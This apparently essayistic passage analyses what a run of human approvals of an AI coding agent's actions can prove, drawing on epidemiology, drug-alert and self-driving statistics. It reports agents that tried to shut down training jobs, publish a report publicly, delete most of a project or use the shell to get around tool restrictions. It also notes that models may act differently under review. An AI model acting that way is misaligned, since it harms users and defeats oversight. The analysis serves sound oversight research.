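How much a run of approvals can prove depends on both its length and the reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer catches nearly every harmful action, 300 straight approvals are good evidence that few of the actions were harmful. If the reviewer catches only one harmful action in twenty, the same 300 approvals are compatible with a harm rate of 20%. Most of the mathematics comes from earlier work on the same problem in disease tests, surgical complications and aircraft software.

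### One equation, three unknowns

The share of prompts that a reviewer rejects, r, is one minus the approval rate, or

r = p × d + (1 − p) × f

where p is the harm rate, d the detection rate and f the false rejection rate. The log supplies only r, and very different combinations of the other three give the same value:

| | Safer agent, careful reviewer | More dangerous agent, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
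| Harm rate (p) | 1% | 15% |
| Detection rate (d) | 90% | 13.6% |
| False rejection rate (f) | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| **Rejection rate (r)** | **3.0%** | **3.0%** |
| Harmful actions that run, per 1,000 prompts | 1 | 130 |

Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The log alone doesn't rule out a harm rate of 15%. That rate would be surprisingly high for ordinary coding work, but we judge this from what we know about coding agents, not from the log.

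Epidemiologists use the same equation, with infections in place of harmful actions and positive tests in place of rejections. Lewis and Torgerson's *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (2012) points out that the data give one piece of information about three unknowns. This made the results of an early Covid-19 survey in Santa Clara County, California, hard to interpret. According to *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020), 50 of 3,330 people (1.5%) tested positive for antibodies. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) found that even a prevalence of zero was plausible if the test's false positive rate was high enough. If that rate was close to its measured value of 0.5%, the prevalence was between 0.4% and 1.8%. The survey team at least had a measurement of the test's accuracy, which most companies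 don't have for their reviewers.

Anyone who does know d and f can solve the equation for the harm rate:

p = (r − f) / (d − f)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that this formula fails when d equals f, because a reviewer who is equally likely to reject harmful and harmless actions provides no information about the harm rate. If d is known but f is not, the formula gives only a range for the harm rate. With a rejection rate of 3%, the harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 3.3% if the reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions, or from 0 to 22% if they catch 13.6%.

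Checking whether the rejections were correct is of limited help. In the table, both reviewers reject 30 of every 1,000 prompts, but about 20 of the careless reviewer's rejections are of harmful actions, compared with about 9 of the careful reviewer's. A manager who audited only the rejections would conclude that the careless reviewer had the better judgement. Such an audit measures p × d, which can be large because the agent is dangerous or because the reviewer is alert.

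### The limit for a clean record

Suppose that the reviewer has approved all n actions in a class and would have caught any harmful one. If p is the harm rate, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on the harm rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. It is about 3/n, an approximation known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when they read of an operation with no complications so far.

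A reviewer who misses some harmful actions rejects a given action with probability p × d (ignoring false rejections for now), so this product takes the place of p:

(1 − p × d)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p × d) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − x) is close to −x when x is small. For 300 approvals and no rejections, the results are:

| Detection rate | 95% upper limit on the harm rate | Chance of the same record if 1% of actions are harmful |
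|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 5% |
| 13.6% | 7% | 66% |
| 5% | 20% | 86% |

If the rate of harmful actions is 1%, about three of the 300 are harmful. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions would approve all three about two-thirds of the time.

The 13.6% and 5% come from one experiment with testers in an artificial setting and are only illustrations here. Yan's participants rejected about 60% of overreaching actions when they reviewed everything, which would give a limit of 1.7%. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a diagnostic test's accuracy depends on the population. A reviewer's accuracy likewise depends on the actions under review, and someone who is good at spotting unwanted purchases may still miss dangerous scripts.

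Veterinary authorities make this correction when they try to show that a region is free of a disease. The standard methods in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* all allow for tests that miss infected animals, but they often assume no false positives. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* that when a disease is rare or absent, officials follow up every positive result until they confirm it or show it to be false. Assuming no false rejections is likewise harmless in the limit above, because false rejections would only make a clean record less likely.

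### Thresholds for granting autonomy

A common rule grants autonomy after ten approvals. Taneja and Weber (2026) calculate in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. They propose that an agent's operator choose a tolerable failure rate for each class of action, then require enough consecutive approvals to rule out anything higher. Their system never grants autonomy for the most severe classes, such as deleting repositories or reading credentials, however long the record of approvals.

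Their figures assume that the reviewer catches every failure. Dividing by the detection rate gives much higher requirements (rounded here in the last two columns):

| Tolerable failure rate | Example | Approvals needed if d = 100% | If d = 13.6% | If d = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Editing documentation | 29 | 220 | 600 |
| 5% | Ordinary shell commands | 59 | 440 | 1,200 |
| 2% | Changing business logic | 149 | 1,100 | 3,000 |
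| 0.5% | A stricter operator's choice | 598 | 4,400 | 12,000 |

Ten approvals in a row from a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions do not rule out the possibility that every action in the class is harmful. That reviewer would approve ten harmful actions in a row 23% of the time.

The rule also resets the count to zero after each rejection, so an agent gains autonomy sooner if its reviewer is inattentive. Taneja and Weber calculate that, with a perfect reviewer, an agent with a failure rate of exactly 5% would need 392 prompts on average to complete a run of 59 approvals. With a reviewer who catches 13.6% of failures, the same agent would need only about 73.

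Restarting the count also undermines the 95% confidence, which applies to a single run of 59 prompts. An agent that can keep trying will eventually complete such a run by luck. If the reviewer catches every failure, an agent that fails 10% of the time, twice the tolerable rate, would need about 5,000 prompts on average. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would reach that number in under two months. An operator could avoid this problem by counting all the rejections so far instead of starting again.

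Luck also matters in a single test. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes an exam for robot skills such as stacking bowls. A skill passes if it succeeds in at least 95 of 100 trials and never triggers a safety abort. A skill that aborts 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without an abort. When the researchers ran four of the skills on 300 further layouts, all four succeeded 96–97% of the time, but their abort rates ranged from almost zero to 3–4%, so a high success rate was a poor guide to how often a skill aborted.

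### How far one answer shifts the odds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a single answer on the odds that an action is harmful. An approval multiplies the odds by (1 − d)/(1 − f), and a rejection multiplies them by d/f. Suppose that 1% of actions are harmful and the reviewer wrongly rejects 3% of harmless ones:

| Detection rate | Chance of harm before the answer | After an approval | After a rejection |
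|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 0.10% | 23% |
| 13.6% | 1% | 0.89% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.98% | 1.7% |

An approval from the careful reviewer cuts the chance of harm by nine tenths, while one from a reviewer with a detection rate of 5% barely changes it.

In every row, a rejection moves the odds further than an approval does, because rejections are rare and harmful actions are more likely to cause them. Reviewers approve almost every harmless action, and careless reviewers also approve most harmful ones, so an approval is likely either way. A rejection may also come with a reason that someone can investigate. A single correct rejection proves that the agent sometimes proposes harmful actions in that class, whereas no number of approvals can prove that it never does.

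A clean record can still provide more evidence than a record with one failure if harm is common enough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the hypothesis that an AI model produces harmful output at a given rate with the hypothesis that the rate is half as high. Kaur measures evidence by the logarithm of the change in the odds. If the given rate is 1%, a test of 520 requests with no harmful output provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a test with one. At 0.1%, the test with one harmful output provides 1.7 times as much evidence as the clean one, and at 0.01% it provides 26 times as much. The two tests provide equal evidence at about 0.13%.

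These rates include only the harm the test detects. If the harm rate is 1% but reviewers catch 13.6% of it, they see harm in about 0.14% of cases. A clean record of 520 approvals then provides about as much evidence as one correct rejection, though it would provide more if reviewers caught all harm.

### When the reviewer may have stopped reading

The calculations so far assume that each answer is an independent check with the same chance of catching harm. In practice the answers are connected. A developer who is distracted during one prompt is probably distracted during the next, and an agent that misunderstands a task may propose several bad actions in a row.

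Veterinary statisticians face a similar problem when they test many animals from the same herd. They divide the sample size by a *design effect*, 1 + (b − 1) × ρ, where b is the number of animals sampled per herd and ρ measures how alike the animals in a herd are, from 0 to 1. Suppose 300 approvals come from 10 sessions of 30 prompts each, with ρ at 0.2 (an invented value). The design effect is 6.8, so the 300 approvals provide about as much evidence as 44 independent ones. Even with perfect detection, the upper limit on the harm rate would rise from 1% to about 7%.

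A worse case is a reviewer who has stopped reading and approves everything. Let q be the chance that this has happened. If the class is dangerous, the chance of n straight approvals is at least q, however large n is, because a reviewer who isn't reading would still produce them. If the class is safe, the chance is at most 1. So no number of approvals can raise the odds that the class is safe by more than a factor of 1/q, which is ten if q is 10%.

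The following table compares a class of actions in which none are harmful with one in which 10% are, assuming that a reviewer who is reading catches 90% of harmful actions. Each figure is the factor by which the record of approvals raises the odds that the class is safe.

| Approvals in a row | Reviewer is certainly reading | 10% chance of having stopped | 10% chance of having stopped, and a reading reviewer rejects 3% of harmless actions |
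|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 17 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 12,500 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 300 | nearly 2 trillion | 10 | 1.0 |

In the last column, the evidence peaks at around 30 approvals and then disappears. A reviewer who reads the prompts will occasionally reject a harmless action, because the wording is unclear or they have changed their mind. At a false rejection rate of 3%, an attentive reviewer would approve 300 harmless actions in a row only about once in 9,000 attempts. After 300 straight approvals, the reviewer has almost certainly stopped reading, so the record contains almost no information about the actions.

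Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. Witnesses make mistakes, so if a long series of them all identify the same suspect, there is reason to suspect that the line-up is biased, for example because the suspect looks different from everyone else. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, a 1% chance of such a bias keeps the probability of guilt below 95%, however many witnesses agree. Even if the chance of bias is only 1 in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses provide less evidence of guilt than three.

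The 1/q limit depends on two assumptions. The first is that a reviewer who has stopped reading catches nothing. If they still catch 5% of harmful actions, evidence eventually builds up again, but slowly, since a class in which 10% of actions are harmful would produce only one correct rejection in 200 prompts. The second is that reviewers are equally likely to stop reading whether the class is safe or dangerous. If safe classes bore people more, a sign that the reviewer has stopped reading would be slight evidence of safety.

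Nobody has measured q directly. When Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners, about a fifth said they approve requests by default, on a question that allowed more than one answer. If q were 20%, a run of approvals of any length could multiply the odds by at most five.

### Harm that nobody records

A record can also be clean because the harm came later or nobody connected it to the agent. An agent might paste a password into a public log, where a stranger uses it three months later, or delete a backup that nobody needs until a disk fails. The developer would have approved either action and had no complaint at the time.

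Medical researchers have a similar problem with drug trials that report no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. Someone assessing an agent has to check what its actions did as well as count the approvals, and wait long enough for harm to appear. If leaked passwords typically go unused for three months, the latest three months of approvals contain almost no evidence about leaks.

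Visible harm is easier to deal with. Suppose that people later notice and record a share s of the harmful actions that the reviewer let through. The combined detection rate is then

1 − (1 − d) × (1 − s)

With d at 13.6% and s at 50%, this comes to 57%, which lowers the limit for 300 clean approvals from 7% to about 1.8%. For actions such as running tests or editing a page that colleagues read every day, the outcome may be much better evidence than the approval. For leaked secrets, s may be close to zero, in which case the record is only as reliable as the reviewer.

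Even obvious accidents often go unrecorded. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven in the United States, but an estimated true figure of 382.

### How long a record rare disasters require

Kalra and Paddock asked whether test drives could show that self-driving cars were safe. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a single death. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by the fatality rate is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the cars' fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles,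 or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Software engineers had come to a similar conclusion more than two decades earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer with no prior knowledge of a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

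After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. A common standard for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An observer who relied on testing alone would need to see a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure to have a 50% chance of a billion more.

Agents that work with important data pose the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose that one action in 100,000 destroys something irreplaceable. To show that the rate is no higher, a company would need about 300,000 clean approvals, even if its reviewers caught every such action. One developer answering 200 prompts every day would take four years to give that many. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of these actions, the company would need 2.2 million approvals, which would take the same developer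 30 years.

A company with many users could collect 300,000 approvals much faster. Littlewood and Strigini accept that very reliable systems exist and that records from many copies can demonstrate their reliability, as with the telephone switches of the American Bell system. But pooling assumes that different users' actions carry similar risks, and it does not improve detection. The agent also has to stay the same while the record builds up. Littlewood and Strigini warn that each attempt to fix a program may introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long period without failures before they can trust the changed version. Companies update the models behind agents every few months, so a record that takes years to collect is of limited use.

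Small risks also add up when an agent acts autonomously. Taneja and Weber give the example of a class of actions with a failure rate of at most 0.5%. At exactly that rate, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that an agent may fail a dangerous multi-step task in every single-attempt test, but can try many times in real use. If it keeps its progress after each failure, it is more likely to finish eventually than an agent that has to start over, although both may have the same clean test record.

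Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who needs very high reliability must have strong grounds for expecting it before testing begins. If a company needs a typical time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand hours, nearly all of its confidence must come from something other than the test. For an agent, good grounds might be that the action can only read files, or that it runs where it can't reach anything valuable, neither of which comes from the approvals.

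### When a review is worth its cost

A careless approval isn't always irrational. If L is the loss from a harmful action and c is the cost of the reviewer's time, the average value of reviewing an action is

p × d × L − c

Meletis and colleagues describe the same trade-off in animal health, where more testing costs more but reduces the expected cost of missing an infection.

The calculation needs a realistic value of p, and the 95% upper limit is usually a bad choice. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that choosing such limits for decisions because they seem cautious can backfire. After 300 clean approvals at a detection rate of 5%, the upper limit on the harm rate is 20%. If a harmful action would cost $10,000, using this limit would imply an expected loss of $2,000 per action, even for a command that hardly ever does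 damage. A better approach is to estimate p from everything known about the action and check how the answer changes if the estimate is wrong.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and causes a loss of $10,000, so the expected loss per action is $10. A review takes 27 seconds of a developer's time, which costs 75 cents at $100 an hour.

| Detection rate | Expected loss prevented | Cost of the review | Net value |
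|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $9.00 | $0.75 | $8.25 |
| 13.6% | $1.36 | $0.75 | $0.61 |
| 5% | $0.50 | $0.75 | −$0.25 |

The review pays for itself only if the detection rate is above 7.5%. False rejections raise that threshold, because each one delays useful work. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 3% of harmless actions and each false rejection costs $10, they add an average of 30 cents to the cost of every review.

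The person who answers the prompt may also bear only part of the loss. If a harmful action would cost the developer $500 in lost time and embarrassment, with the rest of the loss falling on the company or its customers, a careful review saves the developer an expected 45 cents but takes 75 cents' worth of their time. The developer is therefore better off clicking "yes", even though a careful review would leave everyone together $8.25 better off.

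Quick approval can make sense even for a developer who bears the whole loss, if they would miss nearly every harmful action however long they looked. Each action they approve without looking still carries $10 of expected harm. Over 1,000 actions, they save 27 seconds per action, worth $750 in total, and the expected loss is $10,000, while the log contains 1,000 approvals and no rejections.

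## Whether actions that look alike carry the same risk

A record of 300 approved `git push` commands is evidence about the next push only if the next push resembles the earlier ones. Relying on repeated approvals therefore assumes that actions in the same class carry similar risk, and that future actions without review will be like past actions with it. The first assumption is unsafe because permission rules usually group actions by the wording of a command, while the harm depends on what the command does when it runs. The second is unsafe because ending the review can change what the agent does.

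### One command with different effects

When an agent runs `git push`, it may send code to a company's private repository (a shared store of code), where colleagues who already have access can see it, or to a public one, where anyone on the internet can. The command doesn't have to name the destination, because git can take it from the project's settings. A colleague can also make a private repository public without changing anything on the developer's computer. An allow rule for `git push` would match in all of these cases.

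Anthropic has tried to fix this by having Claude Code's automated reviewer check whether the destination is public, private or trusted before a push runs. But an allow rule bypasses that check, so a developer who once clicked "don't ask again" for `git push` presumably loses this protection.

Narrower classes help because the actions in them are more alike, but each class then has fewer approvals. Suppose that 295 of the 300 approved pushes went to private repositories and 5 to public ones, and that the reviewer would have caught any harmful push. The 95% upper limit on the harm rate is then about 1% for private pushes but 45% for public ones, because five approvals are very little evidence.

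Rules for *interpreters*, programs that run whatever code they receive, have the opposite problem. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` covers both of these:

- `python report.py`, which might draw a chart;
- `python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('uploads')"`, which deletes the folder `uploads` and everything in it.

A thousand approvals of programs that draw charts are no evidence that the next program won't delete something. Yet according to Anthropic, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had an interpreter rule in June 2026, which approves in advance any program run through a given interpreter. Another 5% allowed any shell command outright, which is much the same in practice. Together they were nearly all of the 49.5% who had written an allow rule for shell commands. Auto mode suspends such rules, but they take effect again as soon as the user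 switches to another mode.

Different commands can also have the same effect, which makes it hard to block an action by forbidding a particular command. An agent forbidden to delete a file with `rm` can use `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python instead. A reviewer who rejects one deletion therefore may not prevent the next.

### Damage from ordinary-looking commands

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports, mostly from GitHub, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe demonstrated attacks, and 83 describe weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. In 52 reports, a filter checked a command's text but missed its effect. In 77, the agent used the shell to get around a restriction on its other tools, for example by printing a file that its file-reading tool was blocked from opening.

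The study also sorts failures of user review into two categories, and neither kind of approval is much evidence about risk. In the 80 cases of *automatic approval*, nobody judged the individual action. In the 31 cases of *uninformative approval*, the user approved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do to their files, so they were judging the wording of the prompt.

The command `cargo build` compiles Rust source code into a working program. A developer might approve it every day for a year. If an attacker then takes over one of the project's outside libraries, the same command can read the developer's login key and change their command-line settings, and the approval prompt would look the same. In another case, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but an unquoted `~` in a shell means the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that instead.

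### Harmless steps with a forbidden result

Harm can also come from a combination of actions in different classes, even when no single class contains it. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, an agent asks to send an auditor raw invoice rows when the user had allowed only summary totals. Reading invoices, writing files and emailing this auditor could each have a record made up entirely of correct approvals. The three steps together would still break the user's restriction, and longer records for each step wouldn't reveal the problem.

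Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval prompt would help. Their prompt states the combined effect of the agent's steps just above the buttons, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer then decides whether this breaks the restriction. A comparison group saw the same facts in a chronological log, and two other groups saw less information.

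| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved, of 120 | Harmless requests approved, of 120 | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33 seconds |

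Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Organising those facts by consequence may also have helped, but the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Organising them made no difference for requests whose danger depended on a chain of several steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30.

A separate test, without volunteers, is more relevant to permission rules. The new prompt relies on a software monitor that records which files the agent made from which others. In 80 scripted situations where the violation depended on earlier steps, the monitor detected 69 violations. Without its memory of earlier steps, it detected 16. An ordinary allow rule also lacks this memory because it matches one command at a time. When the agent's actions weren't compared with what the particular user had forbidden, the monitor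 detected 30 of the 80 and raised more false alarms.

The monitor also reduced actual harm when it could block actions. Two small language models carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attack runs without it, and in 6 and 7 with it. Each model also completed four fewer tasks in 120 harmless runs with the monitor. The attacks were scripted, and the monitor had a complete record of what the agent did. When the record had gaps, it detected 51 of the 80 violations instead of 69.

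### Grouping by tool, consequence or reversibility

A designer can group actions by what they lead to, or by whether anyone can undo them, instead of by command.

| Classes based on | Example | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool or command | All commands beginning with `git push` | Where the code goes, and other commands with the same effect |
| Consequence | Everything that sends or publishes information | How much is at stake, who receives it, and whether the user asked for it |
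| Reversibility | Everything the user can undo | Harm that happens before anyone undoes it, and leaks, which nobody can undo |

Yan's rules for people without a software background grouped actions by their consequences. One rule about deletion therefore covers the many ways to delete a file, but the categories are broad. Yan's category for sending or publishing information evidently included both the call to the airport, which most participants approved, and the public post about the user's travels, which most rejected when they reviewed every action. A long record of approved calls would be a poor reason to allow posts.

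Software also has to work out the consequence before it can apply the rule. Yan built a version in which a language model reads each tool's name, description and input format and labels what the tool can do. On 100 tools it hadn't seen before, its labels matched human annotators' labels exactly for 69% and agreed on the main action for 90%. Yan had deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model would probably do better on a typical set. Even a correct label describes the tool rather than a particular use of it, so an email tool has the same label whether the agent is writing to one colleague or to 10,000 customers.

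Reversibility is also attractive because an agent needs a weaker record to act alone if the user can easily undo its mistakes. But whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances at that moment. `git reset --hard` is harmless if there are no uncommitted changes, but can destroy a day's work if there are many. Anthropic now shows its automated reviewer the state of the project before such a command runs.

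Users also often cannot undo the damage. Among file-damage reports with a known outcome, recovery was easy in 31%, took substantial effort in 29% and was partly or wholly impossible in 40%. Agents caused harm by overwriting files slightly more often than by deleting them (44% against 39%), although an edit sounds milder than a deletion. Most users noticed the damage immediately, but in 10% of the reports with this information they noticed it only later, and in 8% they never did.

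I would combine the three, for example by allowing edits only to files that have a saved copy and are inside one project. Each added condition makes the class of actions more uniform, but fewer past approvals count toward it.

### Drug alerts that doctors usually override

Hospitals have faced a similar decision. Prescribing software warns doctors when a new drug may interact badly with one the patient already takes, and doctors override most of these warnings. If they nearly always override a particular alert, switching it off seems sensible. Overriding an alert is like approving an agent's action, because the doctor goes ahead after a prompt to reconsider.

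In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) studied a large hospital in Rotterdam where doctors had overridden 1,963 drug-interaction alerts in October 2005. The researchers chose 24 common alerts that accounted for 72% of these overrides. They showed each alert to 18 doctors and 6 hospital pharmacists and asked whether the hospital could turn it off everywhere without making patients less safe, and why.

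The 24 experts didn't unanimously agree to switch off any alert. The alert that most experts wanted to switch off, a warning about combining insulin with certain heart drugs, had the support of 13. The experts favoured switching an alert off in only 145 of their 576 answers, about a quarter. Surgeons did so in 5 of their 144 answers and pharmacists in 64 of theirs.

Their reasons, which van der Sijs (2009), in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, describes in more detail, mostly came down to differences in the circumstances behind identical alerts:

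- *Monitoring.* Specialists in internal medicine and cardiology routinely measured patients' potassium levels and often saw no need for alerts about potassium. Surgeons admitted that they didn't measure it regularly, and wanted to keep the alerts.
- *Intention.* A cardiologist may combine two drugs precisely because together they slow the heart. The same combination could harm another doctor's patient.
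- *Divided knowledge.* A urologist may prescribe one drug and an internist the other, with neither knowing both well.
- *Order.* Starting an ACE inhibitor, a type of blood-pressure drug, in a patient who already takes a diuretic can cause a severe drop in blood pressure. Adding the diuretic second doesn't need the same precautions, but doctors saw an alert then too.

The first two have direct equivalents among coding agents. A developer with hourly backups can easily recover from a deletion that would seriously harm a colleague without any, and someone resetting a test may want a command that wipes a database.

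The more often doctors overrode an alert, the more experts wanted to switch it off (a correlation of 0.44), but the experts' answers showed no such correlation with the official ratings of how serious each interaction was. The alert for combining potassium with drugs that make the body retain it had the highest of six seriousness ratings, yet 11 of the 24 experts wanted to switch it off. Many justified their answers by saying that a danger was well known. Van der Sijs objects that doctors who know about a danger can still make a slip when they are busy or interrupted.

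The study collected expert opinions and didn't measure whether switching off any alert would have harmed patients. Agreement was also easier to reach within a single specialty. The internists all agreed that four alerts could be switched off for their own specialty, which would have removed about 19% of the alerts they overrode. By the same logic, one developer's record on one project is a better basis for an allow rule than a record pooled across a company.

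In 2007, after complaints about too many alerts, the Dutch national drug database cut the list of drugs that trigger a warning about a dangerous heart rhythm from 30 to 20. A later experiment in van der Sijs's thesis applied the new list to 49 patients whose doctors had overridden the old warning and who had heart recordings from before and after. Fifteen of them were at increased risk. The shorter list would have reduced the alerts from 49 to 23, but it would have missed 8 of those 15 patients. The remaining alerts would have been no more accurate, with 30% concerning a patient at risk, compared with 31% before. The list was based only on the drug, but the risk also depended on factors such as age, heart disease and kidney function.

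Doctors had overridden all 49 of these warnings, so almost a third of the overrides concerned a patient at increased risk. The share across the whole hospital was probably lower, because patients who have heart recordings tend to be sicker. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined a larger sample from American primary care, made up of 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. It found that 68.2% were appropriate, so a similar share to the hospital's, about a third, were not.

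### What changes when the review ends

Even a class whose past actions were alike can become more dangerous later, because the company behind the agent may replace the model or the work may shift. Suppose that 0.1% of pushes to private repositories and 20% of pushes to public ones are harmful. If 5 of 300 pushes are public, the average harm rate is about 0.4%, and the chance that none of the 300 did harm is roughly one in four. If the developer then moves to a project where 30% of pushes are public, the harm rate rises to 6%, although the agent is no worse at either kind of push.

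Ending the review can itself cause such a shift, because people give an agent bigger jobs when they no longer have to supervise it. Anthropic advertises this as a benefit. It says that auto mode makes it practical to leave a model running for hours on a large task, and that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, the people who use it produce about 25% more pull requests, though they may have been more productive to begin with. In one long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors, but the automated reviewer blocked the commands. A record of short, supervised tasks would probably contain no commands like these.

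Small changes in the environment can also change what an agent does. When an upload to an internal drive failed, another agent at Anthropic tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and the automated reviewer again stopped it. The agent had no reason to try anything else while the drive was working, so even hundreds of successful uploads would have been little evidence of what it would do when one failed.

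Permissions can also outlast the task they were granted for. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deletions so that the agent could remove some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

A model may also act differently when it expects a person to review its actions.

Finally, the reviewers helped to produce the good results in the record. If they reject a share d of harmful actions, ending the review multiplies the harm that gets through by 1/(1 − d). That is a tenfold increase if they catch 90% of harmful actions, but only about a 16% increase if they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did. A careful reviewer's record is therefore good evidence about the agent's proposals, but it can make unsupervised results look much better than they would be. The results hardly change when a careless reviewer stops reviewing, but that reviewer's approvals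 were weak evidence.

This formula leaves out what the agent learns from a correction. For example, an agent has to write 20 database queries for a report and uses the wrong year in the first. The reviewer rejects that query and explains why, and the agent gets the other 19 right. The log contains one rejection in 20, which looks like an error rate of 5%, but without the reviewer all 20 queries would have been wrong.

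### Takeovers in self-driving tests

Companies that test self-driving cars have the same problem. During early tests, a *safety driver* sits behind the wheel and takes over if something looks dangerous. *TreeIRL* (2025), which describes a driving system and its road tests, says the number of collisions in such tests "will always be 0" because the safety driver intervenes first. That is an exaggeration, since safety drivers can fail, but a clean collision record clearly reflects the combined performance of the car and the driver.

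The obvious alternative is to count takeovers. California required companies to report these "disengagements" every year, along with the miles their cars drove. Claims Journal (2020) described the reports as the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. Companies readily publicised good figures. Waymo (2019), for example, announced that its rate on California roads had halved to one takeover per 11,017 miles in 2018.

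A low count can mean that the car drives well, that the roads were easy, or that the driver was slow to react. A high count may come from a cautious company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. The count therefore has much the same weakness as a reviewer's rejection rate. The law firm Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* collects complaints from the industry, including Waymo's statement that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology. It also warns that the count rewards companies for testing in easier conditions.

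California has since dropped the measure. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for new rules, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says that the old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now have to report a takeover only if a malfunction prevented the system from driving reliably. The industry had asked for this change, and it gives companies some discretion over which takeovers to report, but the new figure should be closer to what the public wants to know.

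Another approach is to estimate what would have happened without the takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that Waymo simulates the few seconds after each takeover to see whether the car would have crashed. This removes some of the driver's contribution from the record, but the result depends on how realistic the simulation is, because the real events can't show what the car would have done. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of driver-assistance systems, acknowledges that its observations don't establish how a conflict would have developed if the system had stayed on. Simulating takeovers also can't reveal dangers that the driver didn't notice. Similarly, a company that replayed only the commands its reviewers rejected, in an isolated copy of a project, would miss the harmful commands they approved.

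Under California's new rules, a company must test its autonomous vehicles with a safety driver and then without one before it can offer a commercial service. Each phase must cover at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That is far too little driving to measure a risk as rare as a fatal crash, so the state also requires a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed explanation of why the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe.

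## Evidence that could justify dropping approval

A company that wants its agent to push code without asking needs to know what share of pushes are harmful and what share of those its reviewers catch. Its approval log doesn't contain either number. Airport operators, wildlife biologists and factory engineers have had to estimate similar numbers, and their methods apply here fairly well, though each takes time and depends on assumptions that can fail.

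The easiest step is to have an expert look at the rejections. Suppose reviewers rejected 30 of the last 1,000 pushes, and the expert finds that 5 of the 30 would have done harm. The review stopped those 5, so dropping it would let through about 5 more harmful pushes per 1,000 if the agent behaves the same afterwards. If that is too many, the company can keep the review without investigating further. If the expert finds none, the review isn't preventing any harm, but finding out why takes more work.

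### Seeded tests

A seeded test measures the detection rate directly, because whoever planted the request knows the right answer. Airports have done this for years with *threat image projection*. The software in an X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides, the software displays a message that the item was fake. Supervisors learn how many fakes each screener catches without anyone having to carry a weapon through the checkpoint.

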